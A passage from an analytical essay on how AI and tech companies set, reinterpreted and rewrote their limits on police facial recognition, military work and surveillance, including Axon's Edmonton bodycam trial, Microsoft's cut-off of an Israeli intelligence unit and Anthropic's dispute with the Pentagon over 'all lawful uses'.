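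Smith also made new commitments. Axon would adjust the system so that it rarely identified the wrong person, even if it missed some people on a police list. A human would check every possible match, and the system would immediately discard faces that did not resemble anyone on the list. Smith did not say what error rate would be low enough, or publish the test results behind his claim of better accuracy.

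### The trial in Edmonton

Up to 50 officers began using the cameras on December 3, 2025, according to Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). The watch list contained 6,341 people whom police had flagged for reasons such as violence or escape risk, and another 724 with at least one serious criminal warrant. The system ran only when officers were recording during an investigation or a call. It did not alert them to possible matches, which trained staff reviewed later at the station.

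Malwarebytes reports that the camera captured anyone within about four feet of the officer, so the software also processed bystanders' faces. Police ran the trial only in daylight because poor light makes matching harder. Axon told the Associated Press that lighting, distance and angle can still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. This disparity was one of the board's main concerns in 2019.

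Axon did not make the matching software and at first declined to name its supplier. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* identified the supplier in 2026 as the Israeli company Corsight AI. A fault had stopped the system from matching faces for a week, and the police asked for three more weeks of testing in January.

Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, received the police force's privacy assessment on the day of the public announcement. The police argued that they had to submit an assessment but did not need her approval. McLeod replied, "There is no exception in the act for pilots" (Biometric Update, *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*). The civilian commission that oversees the force had reviewed the project in September and raised no objection, because it was only a test. Kate Robertson, a researcher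 at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, called the project probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance program she had seen in Canada (Citizen Lab, *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams*, 2026).

The trial departed from the board's recommendation, which Axon had accepted and which covered development and specifically mentioned adding face matching to body cameras. It did not break Axon's literal promise of 2019, since testing a product with one police force is not the same as commercializing it.

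Friedman told the Associated Press, "A pilot is a great idea", but said Axon should disclose its evaluations and that police and vendors should not make the decision by themselves. He wanted evidence that the technology had improved since his board rejected it. Greater accuracy would be a proper reason to decide differently than in 2019, because the board had based its advice on poor accuracy. Without published results, outsiders cannot tell whether Axon has that reason or has just become less cautious.

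In April 2026, McLeod was still reviewing the project, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026). The police were due to report on the trial before taking any further steps.

### Who decides when a refusal ends

| Company | What it refused | What could end or avoid the refusal | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Facial recognition for US police departments | A national law grounded in human rights | Ban still in its product terms in September |
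| Amazon | Police use of its facial recognition | At first a date, June 2021; since then, a decision by Amazon | Suspended indefinitely under the 2021 extension |
| IBM | General-purpose facial recognition software | Building a system for a particular customer | 2020 withdrawal still limited to general-purpose products; Home Office contract signed in 2023 |
| Axon | Selling face matching on body cameras | Evidence that the technology is reliable enough | Field trial completed; police report pending in April |

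Microsoft's condition is the only one of the four that depends on another institution, so a sales manager cannot satisfy it by finding a better algorithm or a more sympathetic customer. It is also consistent with the idea that elected legislators should decide how police use a powerful technology. But Congress might permit more than Microsoft's critics would like. The European Union, for example, bans real-time face scanning by police in public but makes exceptions for serious crimes such as kidnapping and terrorism. If Congress passed a similar law, Microsoft would again make much of the decision itself, because it would have to judge whether the exceptions were narrow enough for the law to be "grounded in human rights".

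If the main objection to facial recognition is that it misidentifies people, it makes sense for a company like Axon to reconsider its refusal when the product improves. But many opponents also object to police being able to identify anyone who walks past, and a more accurate system makes that easier. Friedman's board recognised this when it asked for democratic approval as well as reliability. Axon justified resuming by citing accuracy, clearer oversight and opinion polls, and started the trial without the public deliberation the board had wanted.

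Conditions also create difficulties for the company if the public takes them seriously. Amazon might have found it easier to end its moratorium quietly if it had never named a date, because the approaching deadline gave the ACLU and others an occasion to demand an extension. IBM's definition gave critics no such occasion to press the company. IBM could sign the Home Office contract without announcing anything, and the public learned from reporters that the contract conflicted with the company's earlier statements.

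The protests put IBM, Amazon and Microsoft under pressure at once, and each responded in a way that suited its own business. They made their announcements within four days of each other, but their differing conditions suggest that they were not persuaded by one another's decisions. A company convinced by IBM's reasons would probably have copied its limits, whereas Amazon tied its limits to a date and Microsoft to a law.

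Motorola Solutions, Axon's main competitor, has also held back. It told the Associated Press that it could add facial recognition to police body cameras but had "intentionally abstained from deploying this feature for proactive identification". It did not rule out doing so later, and it named no date, law or level of accuracy that outsiders could use to judge a change of mind. The word "proactive" also leaves room for matching faces after an incident, and officers in Edmonton received their results only after the event.

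## Policies rewritten and surveillance customers refused, 2024 to 2025

Amazon and IBM never withdrew their refusals on facial recognition, but later described them more narrowly. Four AI developers changed their rules on military work more visibly. OpenAI deleted a ban in January 2024, and Google deleted its list of excluded applications in February 2025. Between those dates, Anthropic and Meta kept most of their restrictions but made exceptions for chosen governments.

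| Company and date | Earlier wording | Later wording | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "activity that has high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare" | No using the service "to harm yourself or others", for example to "develop or use weapons" | A news site noticed |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | Bans on weapons, battlefield management and most police uses, with no exception for governments | Similar bans, but Anthropic may "tailor use restrictions" for "certain governmental customers" | Anthropic announced it |
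| Meta, November 2024 | No use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, [and] espionage" | The same ban, with an exception for US defence agencies and their contractors | Meta announced the new customers without mentioning the ban |
| Google, February 2025 | No weapons, and no surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | "Appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" | Google published new principles, and reporters pointed out what was missing |

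### OpenAI drops "military and warfare"

OpenAI rewrote its usage policy on January 10, 2024. The new policy still banned weapons but no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI did not announce the deletion. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported it two days after the rewrite.

OpenAI said it wanted to make the page "clearer" and "more readable". A spokesperson, Niko Felix, called "Don't harm others" a "broad yet easily grasped" principle but declined to say whether it ruled out all military use. In a later email, Felix said OpenAI had changed the page because it wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to Verdict, a spokesperson said "it was not clear whether these beneficial use cases would have been allowed" under the old word "military".

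The old wording was ambiguous on this point. It gave "military and warfare" as an example of activity with a high risk of physical harm, and securing open-source software carries little such risk. But OpenAI could have resolved this by exempting cyber defence. Instead, it removed the whole phrase, which also allowed work that the old wording had plainly excluded.

OpenAI's new policy referred to "the flexibility to use our services as you see fit", as The Independent's *ChatGPT company quietly softens ban on using AI for military* noted. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about the risks of military use, told The Intercept that the policy emphasised "flexibility and compliance with the law". Armies can lawfully develop weapons and fight wars, so a policy based on legality permits a great deal. Khlaaf also warned that language models' errors and biases would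 lead to more civilian casualties.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, said a ban limited to weapons "leaves open a space for OpenAI to support operational infrastructures". She thought it would be disingenuous to treat a weapon as separate from the command systems that direct it.

OpenAI had a better case for rewriting its ban on military use than its remarks about readability suggested. A ban on all military use would cover even an army's payroll, and The Intercept found signs that US military personnel were already using custom versions of ChatGPT for paperwork. The year before, OpenAI had been unwilling to say whether it would enforce the ban as the Pentagon's interest grew, and people who rely on a ban that the company may not enforce are worse off than if they knew there was none.

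### Exceptions for chosen governments

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) had no exception for governments. It prohibited businesses from using Claude for "battlefield management applications" and allowed US law enforcement little beyond office work and searches for missing persons. The version that took effect on June 6, 2024, had similar restrictions but added a clause that lets Anthropic agree on different restrictions with selected governments.

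Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* described the first exceptions. Selected agencies could use Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis". Anthropic's examples were exposing secret attempts at sabotage or political influence, fighting human trafficking, and warning of possible military activities early enough for diplomacy. Anthropic justified the exceptions by citing governments' distinctive needs, missions and legal powers. The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a category in the company's safety policy that then covered all its public models. Anthropic would therefore have to make a new decision before extending them to a more dangerous model.

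Anthropic's announcement also listed what the company still prohibited, including "the design or use of weapons". This made the weapons clause in the June 2024 policy sound stricter than it was. The 2023 policy had forbidden customers to "utilize" weapons with Anthropic's help, but the June 2024 version instead forbade them to "produce, modify, design, market, or distribute" weapons and omitted their use. The omission may have been a drafting slip, because the same policy banned facilitating "any act of violence", and the current policy covers software for operating weapons.

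The main weakness of these exceptions is that outsiders have to trust Anthropic's description of them, because the company published the clause and some examples but not the contracts. The examples are also reassuring. Early warning of another country's military plans may give diplomats time to prevent a war, as Anthropic hopes, but it can also help an army strike first.

Meta's exception was broader. Anyone can download and run its open Llama models, but its acceptable use policy ruled out military work and espionage. In November 2024, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) that Meta was making Llama available to US defence and national security agencies and the companies that supply them. The partners included Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril, a maker of drones and military software. NDTV reported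 that Meta made a similar offer to agencies and contractors in the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

Some of the uses Clegg described were mundane, such as summarising aircraft maintenance documents. But Scale AI was adapting Llama for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities", which is clearly military work. Meta is also an investor in Scale AI (Fortune, 2024).

Clegg argued that China and other competitors were racing to develop open models, and that the United States and its allies would be safer if the world built on American ones. His post did not mention that Meta's policy had prohibited such uses, or list any that were still off limits to the new customers. He described the ethical and lawful use of AI for national security as "the responsibility of countries", whereas Anthropic had kept some restrictions that it would enforce itself.

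Critics of open models object that Meta can do little to enforce its ban on everyone else. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on an early version of Llama. Meta called the use unauthorised but could not take the model back. It therefore could not stop hostile armies from using Llama in ways the exception allowed friendly ones to. This weakens the case for the ban, though a contractor such as Lockheed Martin would be much more likely than a foreign army to obey it.

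### Google replaces its list

On February 4, 2025, Google published new AI principles without the list of applications it would not pursue. In a blog post, two executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, wrote that countries were competing for AI leadership, that democracies should lead in AI development, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together to support national security. News organisations reported the same day that the bans on weapons and surveillance were gone, which the executives had not pointed out.

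Google's new principles keep parts of the old list but use them differently. The old list treated international law and human rights as grounds for ruling out a technology. Google now promises human oversight and due diligence to align its work with them, as well as with "user goals" and "social responsibility". It also now applies a test like the one in the old harm clause, which weighed benefits against risks, to its AI generally, including work that the old weapons clause would have ruled out regardless of the benefits.

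In Kaplow's terms, Google replaced a set of rules with a standard. EPIC's complaint that the company should honour its earlier commitments is strongest on this change, because a standard leaves so little to hold the company to. An engineer who could once have shown that a project was a prohibited weapon would, under the new principles, have to persuade managers that its risks outweighed its benefits.

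Google's best defence is that circumstances had changed since 2018. Language models had become useful to governments in many more ways, and rival states were investing heavily in them. Such changes can justify reconsidering an earlier decision, but a revision based on them would need to say which military work had become acceptable and why. Google also removed its limits on surveillance without explaining how international competition affected them.

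### The contracts before and after

OpenAI was already working with DARPA when it explained its January 2024 policy change. That December, it announced a partnership with Anduril to improve defences against drones. OpenAI's models would help operators detect approaching aircraft, assess the threat and respond. The company presented the work as defensive and consistent with its policy.

The old ban on "military and warfare" would have ruled out the Anduril partnership. Whether the new policy allows it depends on what counts as a weapon. The work resembles the "operational infrastructures" that Suchman had predicted OpenAI would support. Felix had also said in January that nobody could use OpenAI's technology to "[destroy] property", and a drone is property. OpenAI could reply that the rule exists to protect people, and that shooting down an attacking drone also protects them. That reply would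 interpret the rule by its purpose, as Fuller argued rules should be interpreted.

In June 2025, the Pentagon awarded OpenAI an agreement to develop prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains". In July, it announced similar awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI, the developer of the Grok models. Each of the four awards was worth up to $200 million. OpenAI's policy 18 months earlier would almost certainly have ruled out an agreement that mentioned warfighting.

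Anthropic's award came about a year after it announced its first exceptions in 2024. Those exceptions covered only foreign intelligence analysis, so most other military uses would have needed a further agreement. Between the two, Anthropic began offering Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies through contractors, as *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* reported. In February 2026, a spokesperson told Axios that the company's discussions with the Pentagon were about "fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance" (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026).

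Military contractors seem to have started working with Llama before Meta made its exception public. Clegg's post described contractors already adapting Llama, and Lockheed Martin had built it into its own AI system. Meta may have given them permission privately, in which case it was letting them do what its published policy prohibited, at least for a time.

Google signed Nimbus in 2021 and won a share of the joint cloud contract in 2022, so it did not delete its list to obtain either contract. The July 2025 award came five months after the deletion, but the timing does not prove that the deletion led to the award. The deletion gave Google more freedom in the work it could do under such agreements, and it no longer had to explain how each one fitted a ban on weapons.

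The order of events is clearest for OpenAI, which said it had changed its policy partly so it could discuss national security work. For the others, the order shows only that no company had to turn down a large Pentagon award because of what it had published earlier.

### Microsoft and the stored phone calls

In September 2025, two companies turned down government customers over surveillance. One was Microsoft, which refused Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit that had reportedly been storing Palestinians' phone calls on Azure since 2022. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) summarises the Guardian's findings that the unit had a "customised and segregated area" of Azure, that the system recorded millions of calls a day, and that intelligence sources said officers had used the calls to prepare airstrikes in Gaza. Leaked documents referred to 11,500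 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, though it was unclear how much belonged to Unit 8200.

Microsoft had already investigated its Israeli business once. The Associated Press had reported that the Israeli army used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, according to SecurityWeek. Microsoft and an outside firm then interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents. In May 2025, Microsoft announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people or that Israel's defense ministry had broken Microsoft's terms.

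After the Guardian's report in August, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second investigation. The lawyers and their technical consultants could not open the ministry's files and instead examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Smith reported on September 25 that these records supported "elements of The Guardian's reporting", including information about the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft then disabled certain subscriptions.

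Smith justified the decision with a principle that he said Microsoft had applied "in every country around the world" for more than two decades, but he cited no earlier cases. He also said that Microsoft's standard terms prohibited the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Neither his message nor the company's final report identifies the clause.

Microsoft's product terms would cover ordinary storage. In a July 2026 copy, their acceptable use policy does not contain the words "mass surveillance". Its closest prohibitions are on using a service "in a way prohibited by law" and "to violate the rights of others". Microsoft's separate code for AI services is more specific. The version in force in 2025 prohibited "unlawful tracking, surveillance, stalking, or harassment" and "ongoing surveillance" of a person using their personal data without their "valid consent".

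Microsoft therefore had to interpret its terms to reach a rule against mass surveillance. The general policy is so broad that applying it requires deciding which rights count. The AI code, taken literally, would prohibit using its services to continuously monitor a single suspected bomber, since suspects do not consent. Smith's principle falls between the two, leaving room for targeted intelligence work but ruling out collecting a whole population's calls. This is a sensible reading, but a customer could not have worked it out from the terms alone.

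Davies and Abraham (2025) report in the Guardian's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* that Microsoft told Israeli officials Unit 8200 had violated its terms by storing the calls. In public, Microsoft was more cautious, saying that the evidence supported parts of the reporting and that it was taking steps to ensure compliance. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, adds that the ministry had a chance to show that its use of the disabled services was consistent with the terms. Microsoft did not publish a finding on whether the ministry had broken a rule.

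According to the summary, Microsoft still provides the ministry with software, professional services, Azure cloud services and AI services, "including language translation". The product terms support such a limited suspension, because they limit any suspension to what is "reasonably necessary". But the Associated Press reported that the army had used Azure for translation, among other things, so Microsoft's approach relies on distinguishing one subscription from another without seeing the contents of either.

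Amnesty International noted that Microsoft was still supplying the ministry for security and military purposes. Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft's Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026) reports that in December 2026 a coalition of legal and human rights groups sent the company a second warning about its remaining contracts. The groups ask whether Microsoft's business as a whole contributes to violations of international law, whereas Smith asked whether a particular service facilitated mass surveillance.

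EFF called the cut-off a positive step and said Google and Amazon had not substantively answered its own questions. Microsoft was freer to act than either company. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that Microsoft, which is not part of Nimbus, had never agreed to the extensive uses by security forces that Google and Amazon had accepted. Microsoft's ordinary terms let it suspend a service, while the Nimbus contract, according to leaked documents, forbids this. By accepting those conditions in 2021, Google may have given up the ability to do what Microsoft did four years later.

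In the final summary, Microsoft promises several changes, including better reviews before national security contracts, guidance for staff and an anonymous channel for reporting concerns. The Decoder points out that the summary doesn't mention the departure of Microsoft's Israel chief, Alon Haimovich, and several other managers. Globes had reported that headquarters was investigating whether the Israeli unit had been open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. If it had not, Microsoft's problem was partly that the people applying its red lines lacked the facts, which a clearer red line would not have given them.

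### Anthropic and domestic surveillance

*Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) reported the other refusal, citing two senior officials who spoke anonymously. They said Anthropic had recently turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies and would not make an exception for some tasks, including surveillance of US citizens. Its policy limited what the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement could do with Claude. Anthropic declined to comment, so the only direct account comes from officials who resented the refusal, and it does not describe any request in detail.

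The refusals were consistent with the June 2024 policy, which prohibited "any official local, state or national law enforcement application", except for office work, searches for missing persons and related uses. The policy also prohibited tracking a person's location or communications "without their consent". Both bans would have applied to a contractor that wanted to monitor people for the FBI.

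That policy protects people everywhere and does not use the phrase "domestic surveillance". The distinction between domestic and foreign came from the government exception, which allowed foreign intelligence analysis, so the surveillance that Anthropic still refused to support was mostly domestic. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* quotes a source who said agencies were using Claude for national security purposes such as cybersecurity, but not for domestic surveillance.

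The officials objected that Anthropic's vague terms let it interpret its rules broadly, and worried that it was enforcing them selectively for political reasons. One said the company was passing moral judgment on how law enforcement agencies do their jobs. Another complaint was that contractors could not simply switch to another model, because in some cases Claude was the only leading one cleared for top secret work.

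They had a point about vagueness, because Anthropic did not define domestic surveillance, and a contractor could not tell whether the term covered searching old case files as well as watching someone's messages. An elected government that answers to courts also has a better claim than a software company to decide how police investigate crime. Albergotti compared Claude with Microsoft Office, whose maker does not ask whether an agency is using Excel to count weapons or pencils.

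The charge of political selectivity is weaker. Anthropic's ban on most law enforcement uses dates back at least to 2023, before the Trump administration took office, and Albergotti himself wrote that its position had "long been in effect". The officials did not identify a similar request that Anthropic had approved for someone else. Part of what they called vagueness was a real difference in policy. OpenAI prohibited "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", so its policy allowed monitoring that the law authorises. Anthropic required the consent of the person being monitored, so a warrant was not enough.

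A harder objection is that Anthropic had already made an exception for intelligence agencies. Under Horty's reason model, if Anthropic had accepted foreign intelligence work only because it was legally authorised, it would also have had to accept lawful domestic surveillance, unless it had some further objection. But Anthropic cited both legal authority and the foreign purpose in its announcement, so it could still refuse work that was only legally authorised. The potential harm also differs, because a government can use domestic surveillance against its own voters and critics. Foreigners have reason to find this defence less satisfying, since the exception gives their privacy less weight.

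New wording on law enforcement had taken effect two days before Albergotti's report. Anthropic explained that the old list of exceptions had sometimes made it hard to tell which uses the policy permitted, which partly concedes the officials' complaint. The November 2026 version of the policy is much clearer. It no longer has a blanket ban on law enforcement uses, but it explicitly prohibits "monitoring in law enforcement investigations" and tracking people through "analysis of previously collected data". A contractor can now tell that old records are covered, and Anthropic would find it harder to give a favoured agency a different answer without a written exception.

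### Rewriting a rule or reinterpreting it

When a company wants to do something that its red line seems to forbid, it can rewrite the red line or read it more narrowly. Rewriting is more honest, because the public text then matches what the company does. Someone who read OpenAI's policy in 2025 would not have believed that the company refused military customers. Readers can also compare the old and new versions, as The Intercept did. Nobody outside Google could compare how it interpreted its weapons clause in 2018 and 2021, because it did not publish those interpretations. Google kept the clause for almost four years after it signed the Nimbus contract, and benefited from both the promise and the contract.

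The case for keeping a written ban is that other people can use it. While Google's weapons ban stood, employees could cite it in meetings, and the whistleblower in the CloudEx case could accuse Google of misleading investors by breaking it. A later manager could also return to a stricter reading without having to persuade the company to adopt a new rule. And a narrow reading can be sincere, since someone at Google could believe that renting servers to a defence ministry is not building a weapon.

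That defence works only if the company discloses its reading. Otherwise, employees can cite a clause in good faith for years without knowing that management has decided it does not apply. A rewrite can be just as misleading if the company hides it or disguises the reason. OpenAI changed its text publicly, but said the change was for readability before it mentioned the work it wanted to do. Google cited national security but did not say which promises it had removed. Anthropic did better in 2024, when it said what it would newly allow and what it would still refuse, although it kept the contracts private.

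Announcing a policy rewrite is therefore more honest than silently narrowing how the policy is interpreted. An unannounced rewrite is only a little better than silent narrowing, because it at least leaves an old version for someone to find. But a person under surveillance gains nothing from a company's announcement that it has dropped its objection, and might prefer a hypocritical company that still felt some pressure to follow its stated policy.

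The same standard applies when a company interprets its rules more broadly. Microsoft enforced a ban on mass surveillance that its general terms did not spell out, and officials accused Anthropic of stretching a term it had not defined. Critics of military contracts tend to welcome such readings, but the customer has the same complaint as Google's employees, that it relied on the published words and the company applied something else. Anthropic has since written much of its interpretation into its policy. In its summary, Microsoft promises more "predictability for our customers", but does not explain how much surveillance counts as mass surveillance.

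## Anthropic's refusal of "all lawful uses", 2025 to 2026

In September 2025, while officials were complaining about Anthropic's limits on domestic surveillance, the Pentagon asked the company to drop its limits on military work. They were discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that gives the department's staff access to commercial AI models. The Pentagon insisted that it and its contractors and subcontractors be able to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

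### The terms before the dispute

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic builds for national security customers. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), a government-specific addendum to the usage policy applied to this work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that, by January 2026, the Pentagon's version of the policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. This went well beyond the exceptions Anthropic announced in 2024, which covered only foreign intelligence analysis.

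Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025 and was appalled by the contracts he inherited. "There's 25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do", he told Pirate Wires (2026), an online publication. He said one term prohibited using Claude to plan kinetic strikes (attacks with physical force, such as missiles or bombs). He thought the Biden administration officials who signed the first agreements had been "asleep at the wheel". But the Pentagon gave Anthropic its $200 million award in July 2025, under President Trump, while both disputed restrictions were in force.

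Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different account in February 2026, when he listed "operational planning" among the Pentagon's existing uses of Claude. Anthropic may have loosened the terms by then, or it may have distinguished planning an operation from planning a strike.

### From the first demand to the ultimatum

Michael and Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026. In a detailed proposal on January 15, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's restrictions were based on its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was "not second-guessing" the military's expertise. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

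By then the Pentagon had made its demand a general policy. On January 9, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days, until July 8, to add "any lawful use" language to any department contract for AI services.

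The phrase "may limit" covers even a restriction that has never stopped anyone from doing anything, so Anthropic could not satisfy the memorandum by showing that its restrictions had caused no trouble. Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that a model does not reliably do what people intend. This came close to directly rejecting Amodei's argument about reliability. Once the rule applied to every supplier, a concession to Anthropic would have been an exception to department policy.

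Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until the afternoon of February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

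Amodei refused on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We cannot in good conscience accede to their request". He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one assumed that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that Claude was essential to it.

The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and accused the company of trying to make the Pentagon "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced what he called a final decision, ordering the supply chain risk designation and telling military contractors to stop all commercial activity with Anthropic. He also required the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

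The negotiations continued anyway. On the morning of March 4, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". That evening, Anthropic received Hegseth's letter, dated March 3, confirming the designation. Anthropic sued. According to Krumins and Ligon (2026) in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, one of its cases was still under way in November.

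Michael's email suggests that the two sides were closer to agreement than their public statements implied. Hegseth had demanded unrestricted access for every lawful purpose, and Anthropic had said that no amount of punishment would change its position. If a deal was close, the Pentagon must have been willing to accept some limit, or Anthropic weaker wording, or they had found a phrase that each could interpret in its own way.

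### What the restrictions could do

Anthropic could neither see nor block what the Pentagon did with Claude, so the two restrictions depended on the Pentagon to comply. An officer who used Claude for mass surveillance would have breached the contract, but Anthropic would have found out only if somebody told it.

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also enforced the two limits through safeguards built into its models. The court's description of the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit" does not entirely rule this out, because Anthropic trains its models to follow human values, and they may decline some requests as a result. But Anthropic had little basis for relying on such refusals, because it had "never tested Claude for those uses", according to its complaint in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

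A contract term can affect behaviour even without technical enforcement. Pentagon lawyers read contracts, and a Palantir engineer asked to build a prohibited tool can point to the clause. This may be why both sides fought so hard over terms that Anthropic could not enforce.

Michael feared that Anthropic might withdraw its software or "put a guardrail in to prevent an operation from happening". Anthropic could do neither to a model already in use, but it could train the next one differently, and the Pentagon's tests might miss the change. Hegseth's memorandum called for deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release, so the Pentagon expected to depend on its suppliers' continued cooperation.

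### The telephone call about missiles

During the negotiations, Michael tested the weapons restriction with hypothetical attacks. In one, hundreds of drones descend on a base at night, and only an AI-directed laser can stop them. Michael says Anthropic's team granted an exception for this. In another, hypersonic missiles are approaching and the military has 90 seconds to act. By his account, Anthropic replied that this might be an exception too, "but just call me every time something happens".

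A defence official gave a similar account in *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. In this account, the weapon was an intercontinental ballistic missile and the meeting took place in January, whereas Michael told the court that the meeting was on December 4. An Anthropic spokesman called the story "patently false" and, according to Albergotti's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (2026), added that "every iteration of our proposed contract language" would have allowed missile defence.

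Michael repeated his claim in a declaration to the court, and told Pirate Wires that 20 people in the room could confirm it. The court found no evidence in the record that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Both accounts could be partly true if someone at Anthropic improvised an answer in the meeting and the company's drafts contained a proper exception. The drafts would be the better guide to what the contract would have meant. By February 24, Amodei was telling the Pentagon that it could use Claude to automate missile defence, and Michael acknowledges that Anthropic was open to such a use in Golden Dome, a planned missile shield based partly in space.

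With a written exception, officers know in advance what they may do. If they had needed permission by telephone, Anthropic would have had to decide during every attack, and 90 seconds is too little time to negotiate. If Anthropic did propose this, the Pentagon was right to reject it.

Michael also objected to written exceptions. "I can't know every exception for a three-million-person department", he said, "nor can I predict the future." Hart used the example of a rule banning vehicles from a park to make the same point, that people who draft rules cannot foresee every case. Courts handle unforeseen cases partly by reasoning from earlier ones. If Anthropic excepted the drone swarm because no human could respond in time, the same reason applied to the hypersonic missile. The contract could have let commanders apply that reasoning themselves and answer to Anthropic afterwards.

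### A question about the Maduro raid

In January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in an operation that used Claude through Palantir's systems. An Anthropic executive later asked someone at Palantir how Claude had been used, and Palantir told the Pentagon. Michael described the question as an attempt "to get classified information" and took it as a hint that Anthropic might withdraw its software. Anthropic denied raising any concerns with its partners beyond routine technical discussions.

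The court considered what appears to be the same incident. The record did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's performance, the law or morality, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use.

Michael's statements are hard to reconcile. In his March memorandum on the supply chain risk, he wrote that the contract "clearly permitted" the use the executive had questioned. But he had complained that Anthropic's terms prohibited planning kinetic strikes, and the Maduro raid involved such strikes. If that prohibition was still in force, Anthropic had good reason to ask what Claude had done. Claude's role in the raid may have been unrelated to the strikes, in which case the Pentagon could have reassured Anthropic without revealing much.

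In his statement of February 26, Amodei addressed the suspicion that Anthropic wanted to supervise operations. He wrote that the company had "never raised objections to particular military operations" or tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". The Palantir incident does not disprove this, because asking a question is not the same as objecting. But Anthropic saw so little of the Pentagon's work that it had few opportunities to object, so its record is weak evidence of what it would have done with more information.

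In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that the two restrictions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". The distinction is fair, because a customer can plan around a kind of use that is excluded in advance, whereas a supplier that reviews missions one by one becomes part of the chain of command. But somebody still has to decide whether a particular mission falls within an excluded use. If Anthropic learned of a mission that it thought did, it could enforce its restriction only by objecting to that operation.

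### The arguments on each side

On weapons, Anthropic mainly argued that current models make too many mistakes, and that an error in an autonomous weapon could kill civilians or American troops. Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and he had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable. He also wanted "proper guardrails, which don't exist today". A better model would therefore meet only part of his objection, because the weapons would also need human oversight.

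Amodei's example of surveillance was the government's purchase of data on Americans' movements, web browsing and associations, which doesn't require a warrant. Each record may be harmless, but AI can combine them into a picture of a person's life, and do so for a whole population. Amodei argued that such surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI. In the emails, Anthropic also raised the practical concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

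The next day, Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) gave another reason, calling mass domestic surveillance "a violation of fundamental rights". This reason affects how long the restriction should last. Congress could answer the first argument by updating the law, and better training could answer the second, but neither would make a violation of fundamental rights acceptable. If a new law passed, people at Anthropic could cite Amodei's statement of February 26 to argue for relaxing the restriction, or the company's statement of February 27 to argue for keeping it.

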